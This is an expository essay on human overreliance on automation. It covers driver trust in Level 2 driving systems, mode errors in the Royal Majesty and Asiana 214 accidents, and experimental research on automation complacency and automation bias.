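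Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers to find when each one reacted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, then was hidden behind the car ahead until that car moved out of the lane. Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted their car to handle the conflict. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between did.

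The timings suggest that, on the whole, high-trust drivers noticed the object about as early as low-trust drivers but acted later. They first looked surprised a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching it, compared with 7.3 seconds for low-trust drivers. But they began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. The drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than high-trust drivers who did not crash, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel.

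Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to how many crashed. Of the 30 drivers under that rule, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training without it. The rule did not make drivers steer any earlier either. This suggests that holding the wheel helps only drivers who have decided to steer.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings need some care. Someone who has just hit a balloon car may say "I trusted it" to explain the crash or to excuse it. The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. They were on a closed track with test staff in the back seat, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28 per cent figure is therefore evidence that a driver can look straight at an obstacle, know the rule, and still leave the response to the car, but it is not an estimate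 of how often this would happen on a public road.

Other experiments also found this delay, but their results differ on the role of trust. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first evasive move later with the automation than when driving by hand, and most drove proactively only in manual driving. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' understanding of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, while their trust in it did not. The difference may come from what the researchers asked. General trust in cruise control differs from the belief that it will brake for a particular obstacle. That belief is closer to what psychologists call a mental model, a person's working idea of what a system does and when.

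### How drivers learn and forget limits

Beggiato and Krems (2013) examined how the first description drivers receive of a system shapes their mental model of it. They divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each group a different account of the same adaptive cruise control. One account was correct, one was idealised and left out the system's problems, and one added problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

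The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports that the mental models of all the groups moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily among people who had the correct account, even though they met the system's limitations on the road. It also rose, from a lower starting point, among those with the overcritical account, but it fell and did not recover among those with the idealised account. The same failures that did lasting damage to trust when they surprised drivers did little harm when drivers had been told to expect them.

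The drivers also had a visual task to do whenever they felt they could spare the attention. Correctly informed drivers did less of it in situations where the cruise control might fail. Drivers given the idealised account learned to do the same only after the first failure. That account thus led drivers to rely on the system too much at first and to distrust it later.

In the simulator, limits that drivers had read about but never met began to fade from their mental models by the second drive. This was a correction for the group given the overcritical account, which described problems that did not exist. But the thesis also reports a study on real roads, in which 15 newcomers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. Limits that had not come up faded here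 too, even though they were real. When drivers never meet a problem they were warned about, they can't tell from experience whether the warning was false or the problem is rare.

Drivers can also form beliefs about a system's limits before reading the manual. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while a system with that name was on. The interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe what the systems did.

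People were more likely to think an activity was safe when asked about "Autopilot" than about any other system name, for every activity on the list. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reports that 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

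Respondents were randomly assigned the name they heard, so differences between them cannot easily explain the gap. It is less clear what they associated with the name "Autopilot". Some will have thought of aircraft and others of news stories about Tesla, even though the brand was left out. The survey also measured opinions, mostly from people who had never driven such a car. Super Cruise was among the names that scored 33 per cent or less, although it was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-off driving. Judging by name alone, people overestimated Autopilot and underestimated Super Cruise.

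### What regular users believe

Owners who use a system every week have much more than its name to judge it by. Between January and November 2021, IIHS researchers surveyed such people for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023). They questioned 200 users of General Motors' Super Cruise in Cadillacs from 2018 to 2021, 202 users of Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist 1.0 in cars from the same years, and 202 users of Tesla's Autopilot in cars from 2015 to 2021. One question was whether they ever felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without having to watch the road, and the correct answer for a Level 2 system is never.

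| Share of each group in Mueller and colleagues' survey | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive itself unwatched | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Thought it safe to look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| Thought the same with the system off | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Had needed to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |
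| Aged 55 or over | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| Men | 68% | 52% | 71% |
| Answered by telephone rather than online | 90% | 50% | 33% |

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points to several features that could have produced the differences in the top row, so the row may not be a simple ranking of designs. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The name ProPILOT Assist presents the system as a helper. Its steering support also stays on while the driver steers, whereas Autopilot's switched off and Super Cruise's paused. Steering along with the system may remind drivers that they are still driving.

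But the study did not assign cars to owners at random. Cadillac owners were older, Tesla owners were younger and mostly male, and the groups also differed in where they lived, how often they drove and how they answered the survey. Mueller and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of who buys it.

A rough check suggests that neither sex nor age alone can explain the 41-point gap between the Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist groups. Suppose the system made no difference to how men answered or how women answered. The share of men differs by 16 percentage points between the groups, so sex could account for at most 16 points of the gap, and only if every man had said yes and every woman no. By the same reasoning, age, as grouped in the survey, could account for at most about 21 points. The two together might explain the gap, as might something the survey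 did not measure, such as enthusiasm for technology or the sort of roads people drive on.

Most of the users who felt comfortable not watching had free-flowing motorways in mind. However, 51 per cent of the comfortable Autopilot users also included major roads with traffic lights, compared with 13 per cent of the comfortable Super Cruise users (about 21 and 7 per cent of each whole group). At the time, General Motors allowed Super Cruise to engage only on motorways it had mapped, while drivers could switch on Autopilot in many more places. Enforcing the limits of the operational design domain may therefore have kept drivers from relying on the system outside it, but half of the Super Cruise users still relied on the system too much where it did work.

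Having to intervene suddenly does not seem to have reduced Autopilot users' overconfidence. They were about twice as likely as the others to have had to do so, yet 42 per cent were still comfortable not watching. They had also owned their cars longer and drove them more often, so they had more chances to run into trouble. The published figures do not show whether the users who had to intervene were the same ones who felt comfortable.

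These findings are self-reported, and the survey excluded owners who had stopped using the system. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare groups and did not try to estimate how common misuse is. However, Mukherjee and colleagues cite 103 interviews with Tesla users that describe similar behavior. Some users knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or its limits were unclear. In the Army researchers' framework, the first group may have made an intent error and the second an appraisal error. Investigators have found both in fatal Tesla crashes.

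### Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

Seven people in the IIHS survey confused being locked out of their system, which happens to drivers who ignore reminders to pay attention, with other interruptions. Asked whether they had ever been locked out, they described times when the system had paused or switched off because they had steered or pressed a pedal.

Engineers call such states modes. The same control, or the same lack of a signal from the machine, means different things in different modes. After a steering correction in a Cadillac of that generation, lane centring resumed once the driver let go, while in a Tesla of the time it stayed off. A driver who switched from the Cadillac to the Tesla and waited for the steering to resume would have made a mode error, which means acting in a way that suits one mode while the machine is in another.

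Drivers have trouble telling which mode a system is in even when they try. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked them what its systems were doing. Nearly everyone understood when the cruise control had detected a car ahead. But most people without training could not tell when lane centring had become inactive, which the car indicated by turning a small green steering-wheel symbol grey. A short introduction to the symbols helped many people notice the change, but they often still could not explain it.

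An airliner has many more modes than a car. Its autopilot can descend at a chosen vertical speed, along a chosen angle, at a chosen airspeed or along a path stored in the flight computer, and the autothrottle has its own modes that depend on the autopilot's. On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. One likely explanation, which the French investigators could not prove, is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and dialled in 33 while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. At an approach speed of about 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 800 feet a minute, but entering 33 in vertical-speed mode commands a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

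Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots' work with cockpit computers, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that automation had changed the nature of mode errors. A simple device changes mode only when the user changes it, so the user makes an error by doing something, such as typing a number in the wrong mode. An advanced autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or approaches a speed limit. One press of a button may also change what several subsystems are doing. Pilots are therefore more likely to make errors of omission, in which they take no wrong action but fail to notice that the aircraft is now doing something else.

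Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for when a crew notices that the aircraft has done something they did not expect, or has failed to do something they did. Earl Wiener, a psychologist who surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, summed up the experience in the questions pilots asked about the computer: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

In a simulator study published in 1994, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737-300 through a scenario full of tasks that tested their knowledge of the flight computer. The pilots handled routine work well. They struggled mostly in unusual, time-critical situations, where they lost track of the active mode or did not know how a mode behaved. Many had been unaware of these gaps in their knowledge because routine flying had never exposed them, just as a commute without stopped vehicles never tests a driver's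 idea of cruise control.

Overreliance is worst when the automation's behaviour looks normal, because the user then has no reason to reconsider who should be in control. A crew that is surprised by wrong behaviour can switch the automation off, and usually does so in time.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and writer on design, argued in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) that poor feedback is at fault and that automating less is the wrong response. Automation has become powerful enough to take over work that people used to do, but it cannot handle every abnormality, and it does not keep people informed as a human colleague would.

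He makes the point with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to either the autopilot or the first officer, and the aircraft slowly develops a tendency to roll to one side. The autopilot keeps the flight level by gradually increasing the opposite control. A first officer would make the same corrections, but would probably remark after a while that the aircraft was handling strangely and needed more and more correction. The captain would then start looking for the cause while there was still time.

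Before a China Airlines 747 rolled out of control in 1985, its autopilot had been correcting for a problem. The corrections were useful in themselves, but they removed the symptom that would normally have alerted the pilots.

Norman contrasts this with a fuel leak on a three-engined airliner. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was dropping and went to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was tilted and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft immediately tended to roll, which confirmed that one wing had become lighter than the other. The autopilot had been masking this leak too, but the crew were talking about what they saw, and one of them knew what a tilted wheel might mean.

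The argument explains much of the evidence from cars. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, the drivers could see the bag but had no sign that the car had not detected it. If a passenger had been steering, the driver might have asked whether the passenger had seen it.

Norman did not think the remedy would be easy. An autopilot that announced every correction would be intolerable, and one that reported only unusual events would need some way to recognise them. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations of a car's actions revealed its errors and made people more anxious, without making them feel safer. Feedback through the steering wheel can also cause problems. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people drive a simulated car that sometimes steered towards a motorcycle. Drivers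 felt that the car understood them less when their steering forces conflicted more with the car's, but they welcomed gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do.

A stronger objection is that feedback can only inform people who notice and understand it. Two accidents, one at sea and one in the air, help show how much Norman's explanation can account for.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

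The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. This account comes from the NTSB's 1997 investigation report.

Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from the last known position, the compass heading and the speed log. This method ignores sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped briefly and added the letters "DR" and "SOL" (for solution) to its small display, but nobody on the bridge noticed. The receiver kept producing latitudes and longitudes in the same format as before.

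The autopilot treated these positions as real ones. It had an alarm that would sound if the GPS position strayed too far from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate, but both figures now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The alarm could catch a GPS receiver that gave erratic positions, but not one that had begun to make the same calculation as the autopilot.

Wind and current pushed the ship west. Over the 34-hour voyage the error grew to about 17 nautical miles, or only half a mile per hour. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour using only the GPS, which always put it on the planned line. A nearby Loran-C radio-navigation receiver was showing the true position, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and they believed the GPS was working.

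On the second evening the ship approached the traffic lanes to Boston, where a buoy should have marked the entrance. The chief officer saw a radar target at about the expected place and time and took it for that buoy, but it was another buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance. Glare from the low sun prevented him from checking by eye.

The second officer took over the watch at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy. He told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course and he assumed the radar had failed to pick the buoy up. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights, then blue and white water ahead. None of these should have appeared on the planned route, but the second officer did not act on them. The depth sounder's alarm might have given a warning, but it was set to zero metres.

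At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB said the probable causes included the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them properly to use it, and faults in the system's design.

Much of this supports Norman. The GPS receiver was no longer in conditions where it could work, but apart from a few chirps and some small letters, its output looked the same as before. A blank screen would have been safer. Yet that evening the officers also had feedback that did not depend on the receiver, from lights, a missing buoy and discoloured water. They interpreted each item to fit the position they already believed in. By then they had more than a day of apparently perfect plots to support that belief, all drawn from a single faulty source.

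### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 because its speed fell too low during the approach, on a clear morning. The captain at the controls was experienced but still in training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so he had to judge the descent largely by eye.

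According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, and the captain selected a mode called flight level change to try to descend faster. In this mode, the autopilot flies to the altitude the crew have selected. They had already set 3,000 feet in case they needed to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so it began to climb and the autothrottle added power. The captain reacted to this automation surprise by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle.

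With flight level change selected, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", in which it stays engaged but no longer controls speed. The captain believed that it would add power if the aircraft became too slow. In most situations, a 777's autothrottle can activate by itself to protect the speed, but it doesn't in hold mode. The word "hold" appeared on the pilots' displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

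At 500 feet, a glance at the airspeed indicator would have shown the correct speed, 137 knots. But the engines were idling, the speed was still falling and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute, much faster than it should have been. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but they began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

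Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed to watch their speed, but argued that the autothrottle's logic was inconsistent and that the warning came too late. Boeing replied that all the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It said the contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, fatigue, and the captain's limited training in visual approaches.

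This case fits Norman's argument less well than the *Royal Majesty* does. The pilots had a mode label and an airspeed indicator in front of them. They also had the thrust levers, which move on a 777 when the autothrottle changes the power, and which stayed at idle. Better feedback might still have helped, such as an earlier alert that named the problem. But the captain also wrongly believed that the autothrottle would always keep the speed from falling too low, so he had little reason to check. Ordinary flights would not have corrected him, because the protection is missing only in an unusual combination of modes, and a pilot can land a 777 many times without encountering it.

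## How steady reliability draws attention away

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the ship's true position on a second receiver, and the pilots of Asiana 214 had an airspeed indicator in front of them. Either crew could have found out within seconds that the automation was not doing what they thought it was, but neither checked in time.

Researchers use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system too seldom or too shallowly, and so missing its failures or catching them late. The word "complacency" came from accident and incident files. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote the coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition covers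 a mood, a belief and a behaviour, but experimenters have mostly studied the behaviour, by counting the failures people catch or recording where they look.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known experiments, in which 40 people worked on a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main version, three tasks ran at once. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. The third task, which a computer did for them imperfectly, was to watch four engine gauges for pointers that strayed from the middle of the scale.

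The 1992 report describes an experiment with 24 people, apparently the first of these experiments. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault cleared anyway, so a participant who had been looking elsewhere might never learn of it.

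For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) in every block. For others, it always caught 9 (about 56 per cent). For the rest, it alternated between the two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

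People whose computer had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose computer varied in reliability caught 82 per cent. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure whether reliability was constant or not.

The participants could evidently monitor the automation when they had no other task. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that when people have three tasks, their attention shifts from the automated one to those that need constant manual work. To explain why steadiness matters, they borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a fixed view of something on first meeting it, and that view hardens each time the thing reappears in the same form. People find it harder to settle on a view of a computer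 that performs well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten.

The computer's level of reliability seems to have mattered less than whether that level stayed constant. In the 1992 report, detection did not differ significantly between the groups with constant high and constant low reliability, which surprised the researchers. At the average detection rate, a participant with the poorer computer would have missed nearly five of its seven failures in each ten-minute block. The subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could have escaped notice. But the result does rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the variable group stayed alert because it met more failures, since it met an average of 4.5 per block and the constant low group met 7.

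The effect of the lost attention can be estimated roughly from these figures. The better computer and a person who catches a third of its failures would together catch about 14.7 of the 16 faults, or 92 per cent. The alternating computer is worse on average, but with a person who catches 82 per cent of its failures, the total rises to about 15.2, or 95 per cent. A buyer who looks only at the machine's reliability can therefore end up with a slightly worse team. This doesn't justify making good machines erratic, because the better computer paired with the more attentive person would reach 98 per cent.

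In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the computer stopped catching faults, so all 16 faults in each block needed a human response. The constant-reliability group improved but still never reached the level of the variable group.

One result does not fit the attention explanation well. If people neglected the gauges because they were attending to the tracking and the fuel, they should have done those tasks better than the people who kept watching the gauges, but the 1992 report found no significant difference. A glance takes so little time that an error score averaged over ten minutes may be too coarse to show the benefit of skipping it. Or people may have stopped looking without putting the spare attention to use.

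### Tests of the attention explanation

An earlier experiment had found almost no complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students each watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer that flagged such pairs, but it failed twice, once in the first half-hour and once near the end.

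Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36. The aid did slow students down the first time it failed. They took 28 seconds to notice the conflict, compared with 14 seconds for students working unaided. At the second failure the times were 26 and 24 seconds, which was not a significant difference. Forty conflicts are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a gap as large as the one between 33 and 82 per cent would have been hard to miss.

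The attention explanation accounts for this easily, since the students had nothing to do except watch the screen, but there are other possible explanations. Thackray and Touchstone had told the aided students that catching the computer's misses was an important part of their job, and suspected that this kept them motivated. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, the instructions put the manual tasks first. The radar students also had to look for a second kind of event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The aid did not help with these, so the students had to keep scanning the altitude figures, where a conflict the aid had missed would also show up.

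Both studies had more failures than a real cockpit would. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested a single failure in a half-hour session. People still did worse when the automated gauges were one of several tasks than when they watched the gauges alone or handled all the tasks by hand. They were also less likely to catch a failure late in the session than early, which suggests that time on watch has its own effect.

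Another possibility was that people missed the faults because the gauges in the early experiments were at the edge of the screen, while the manual tasks occupied the centre. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre and tested 12 people, 6 with constant and 6 with variable reliability. People again monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. As before, there was no sign that they had traded performance on one task for performance on another.

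Duley and colleagues (1997) went further and superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone following the target was looking at the gauges as well. People still missed failures, so looking at a display evidently does not guarantee taking in what it shows. This makes complacency harder to measure, because eye tracking can show that a supervisor never looked at a gauge, but not whether one who did look was paying attention.

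Most of these participants had no flying experience, but Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found a similar effect in general-aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. When the pilots had other flight tasks to do, they detected fewer engine faults with an automated monitoring system than without one.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. But when it missed one conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This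 supports the attention explanation more directly than a detection score does.

Extra practice does not seem to help much, since it mostly gives people more experience of the machine working. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 minutes of training with 60 in an experiment with 120 non-pilots. In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

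Ordinary learning may be enough to produce the effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated neural network that reproduces the poor monitoring, the benefit of variable reliability and the influence of task complexity. Roughly, the network keeps learning while the automation makes the responses, so it learns not to respond. A system without moods or attitudes can therefore behave as complacent people do, though people may do so for different reasons.

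### How often a person should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. A supervisor with several machines to watch cannot watch them all continuously. How often to check each one depends on how often it fails, how serious a failure would be and what else needs attention. If a machine rarely fails, the best strategy is to check it rarely, and someone who follows it perfectly will still miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than a stated optimal rate, and too sceptical if they check more often.

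The gauge task can be used to illustrate the argument. Suppose a failure stays visible for *D* seconds and a person glances at the gauges every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least *D*. If one glance is enough to spot a failure, the person will catch this share of them:

share caught = *D* ÷ *T*

If *D* is ten seconds, a person who catches 33 per cent of failures is glancing about every 30 seconds, and one who catches 82 per cent is glancing about every 12 seconds. Glancing every 30 seconds does not sound negligent for someone who is also steering and managing fuel.

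The chance that a given glance finds a failure is the number of failures per second multiplied by *D*. That is 2 ÷ 600 × 10, or 1 in 30, with the better computer and 7 ÷ 600 × 10, or about 1 in 9, with the poorer one. With the better computer, a glance is therefore worthwhile only if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as taking the glance. The researchers told people to supervise the gauges and also to focus on something else, but did not specify how much worse it was to miss a failure than to take a glance.

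*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) makes a fuller calculation by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention in this kind of simulation. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied it to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this improvement was inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people come to take the machine for granted.

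The objection succeeds against the claim that 33 per cent was too low in the 1993 results, since nobody can say that without agreeing how serious a missed failure is. It is weaker against the finding that constant reliability changes how people monitor. The variable group had the same instructions as the two constant groups, and its average failure rate fell between theirs. It is hard to see how any one view of how serious a missed failure is could justify frequent checking in that group and infrequent checking in both of the others. People whose machine's reliability keeps changing do have an extra reason to check, because each check helps show how well the machine is working now, but the constant groups had no guarantee that their machines' reliability would stay the same.

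Later researchers responded by building a standard for sufficient checking into the experiment. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis and counted how many the participant checked. Participants checked too few, and those who accepted a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Someone could still argue that a complete check was not worth the time it took. But the measure no longer depends on whether a failure occurs, so researchers can detect insufficient checking even when nothing has gone wrong.

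### Automation bias

The machine in Bahner and colleagues' experiment diagnosed faults for participants, while the one in the gauge experiment dealt with the faults itself. A ready-made diagnosis encourages automation bias, in which the aid's answer replaces the person's own search. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, largely from work on cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

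Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed, for example by not loading a new altitude or heading correctly. The pilots missed about half of these failures. Every pilot who received a false message that an engine was on fire shut the engine down, although its other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had not shown.

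Shutting the engine down may have been defensible, since a multi-engine aircraft can fly with one engine off and an unchecked fire can destroy it. The false memories are a clearer problem, because a pilot who wrongly remembers a second instrument confirming the fire will leave the simulator trusting fire messages more than the evidence supports.

Skitka also compared people with and without an aid on the same events, which shows how the aid helped and hurt performance. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report 6 and gave wrong advice on 6.

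| Average number of events handled properly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave wrong advice | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other results from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow, so they seem to have received full marks for those six events.)

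Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed the wrong advice all six times.

Yet the aid improved the overall score by five events, so anyone who had to choose between using it and going without should have used it. The errors came from how the students used it. A student who kept the aid but checked it well enough to handle all 12 of its failures would have scored about 95. A supervisor can therefore be right to leave the automation on and still misuse it by not watching it closely enough.

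Skitka gives two explanations for commission errors. People may stop looking for information once they have the aid's answer, or they may see contrary information and give it less weight. There is evidence for both. Bahner and colleagues found that the people who followed a false diagnosis had usually checked less. In later experiments by Manzey's group, however, some people checked every reading that could have exposed a false diagnosis and still followed it. Telling supervisors to look at more instruments would help with the first problem but not the second.

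Having a second crew member does not reliably prevent automation bias either. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in teams as well as individuals, and in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Their conclusion about training may be too strong, because participants in an experiment by Bahner and colleagues who had experienced failures of the automated aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not enough.

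### Trust and temperament

Questionnaires about trust only weakly predict who will miss a machine's failures. Trust is only one of several possible influences on how often people check. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) examined trust in two studies, along with the system's reliability, the difficulty of monitoring it and the operator's experience. Two people who trust a gauge equally may check it at different rates because one of them finds the tracking harder.

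Skitka's students don't fit the trust explanation well, because they underestimated the aid. They thought it reported about 81 per cent of events, when it reported 94 per cent, and they also underestimated the accuracy of its advice. If they had acted on those beliefs, they would have checked the aid more than its record called for. In the Army researchers' framework, an appraisal error of this kind leads towards disuse, but the students misused the aid by relying on it too much.

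This complicates the idea that people choose between themselves and the machine by weighing trust against self-confidence. Lee and Moray's operators deliberately chose whether to run a pump by hand or leave it to the controller. Glancing at a gauge is a much smaller decision. People make it hundreds of times an hour, mostly without noticing, and their considered opinion of the machine may have little effect on it.

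Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman devised the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) summarises an experiment in which 40 students completed the scale and then did the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks in two 40-minute sessions. High scorers did worse at monitoring the automated system, and the experimenters concluded that personality partly determines who becomes complacent.

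But the high scorers also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked better. Scores on the scale also correlated with scores for everyday lapses of attention and memory (0.71) and for proneness to boredom (0.60). The high scorers may therefore have been people whose attention wanders from any task, automated or not.

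### Parasuraman and Manzey's combined model

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency in monitoring and automation bias in decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, a person's initial tendency towards complacency depends on the machine (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much it does), the person's attitudes and personality, and the situation. That tendency affects attention when the person has other tasks to do, is tired or is poorly motivated.

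The bias in attention can take two forms. A person may check fewer sources of information, like the controllers who seldom looked at the radar, or may look at a source without taking in what it shows, as with the superimposed gauges. In both cases they know less about the situation than they should. They may then miss a problem that the automation fails to report, which is an omission error, or follow its bad advice, which is a commission error.

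Usually, though, the machine works, so a skipped check would have found nothing and the person has saved some effort. This makes them more likely to skip the next check. Parasuraman and Manzey compared the process to learned carelessness, in which people become less careful because their carelessness keeps going unpunished. A failure with noticeable consequences makes people check more, at least for a while, but such failures are rare with a very reliable machine.

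Skipping checks can also distort people's view of the machine's record. Suppose participants in the gauge experiment knew about every fault the computer caught, because the red light came on, but only about the missed faults they caught themselves. In each block, someone with the poorer computer would have counted 9 faults that it caught and about 2.3 that it missed. That computer would have seemed to catch 80 per cent of faults, when it really caught 56. The better computer would have seemed to catch about 95 per cent instead of 87.5. Checking less therefore makes the machine seem more reliable, which makes further checking seem less necessary.

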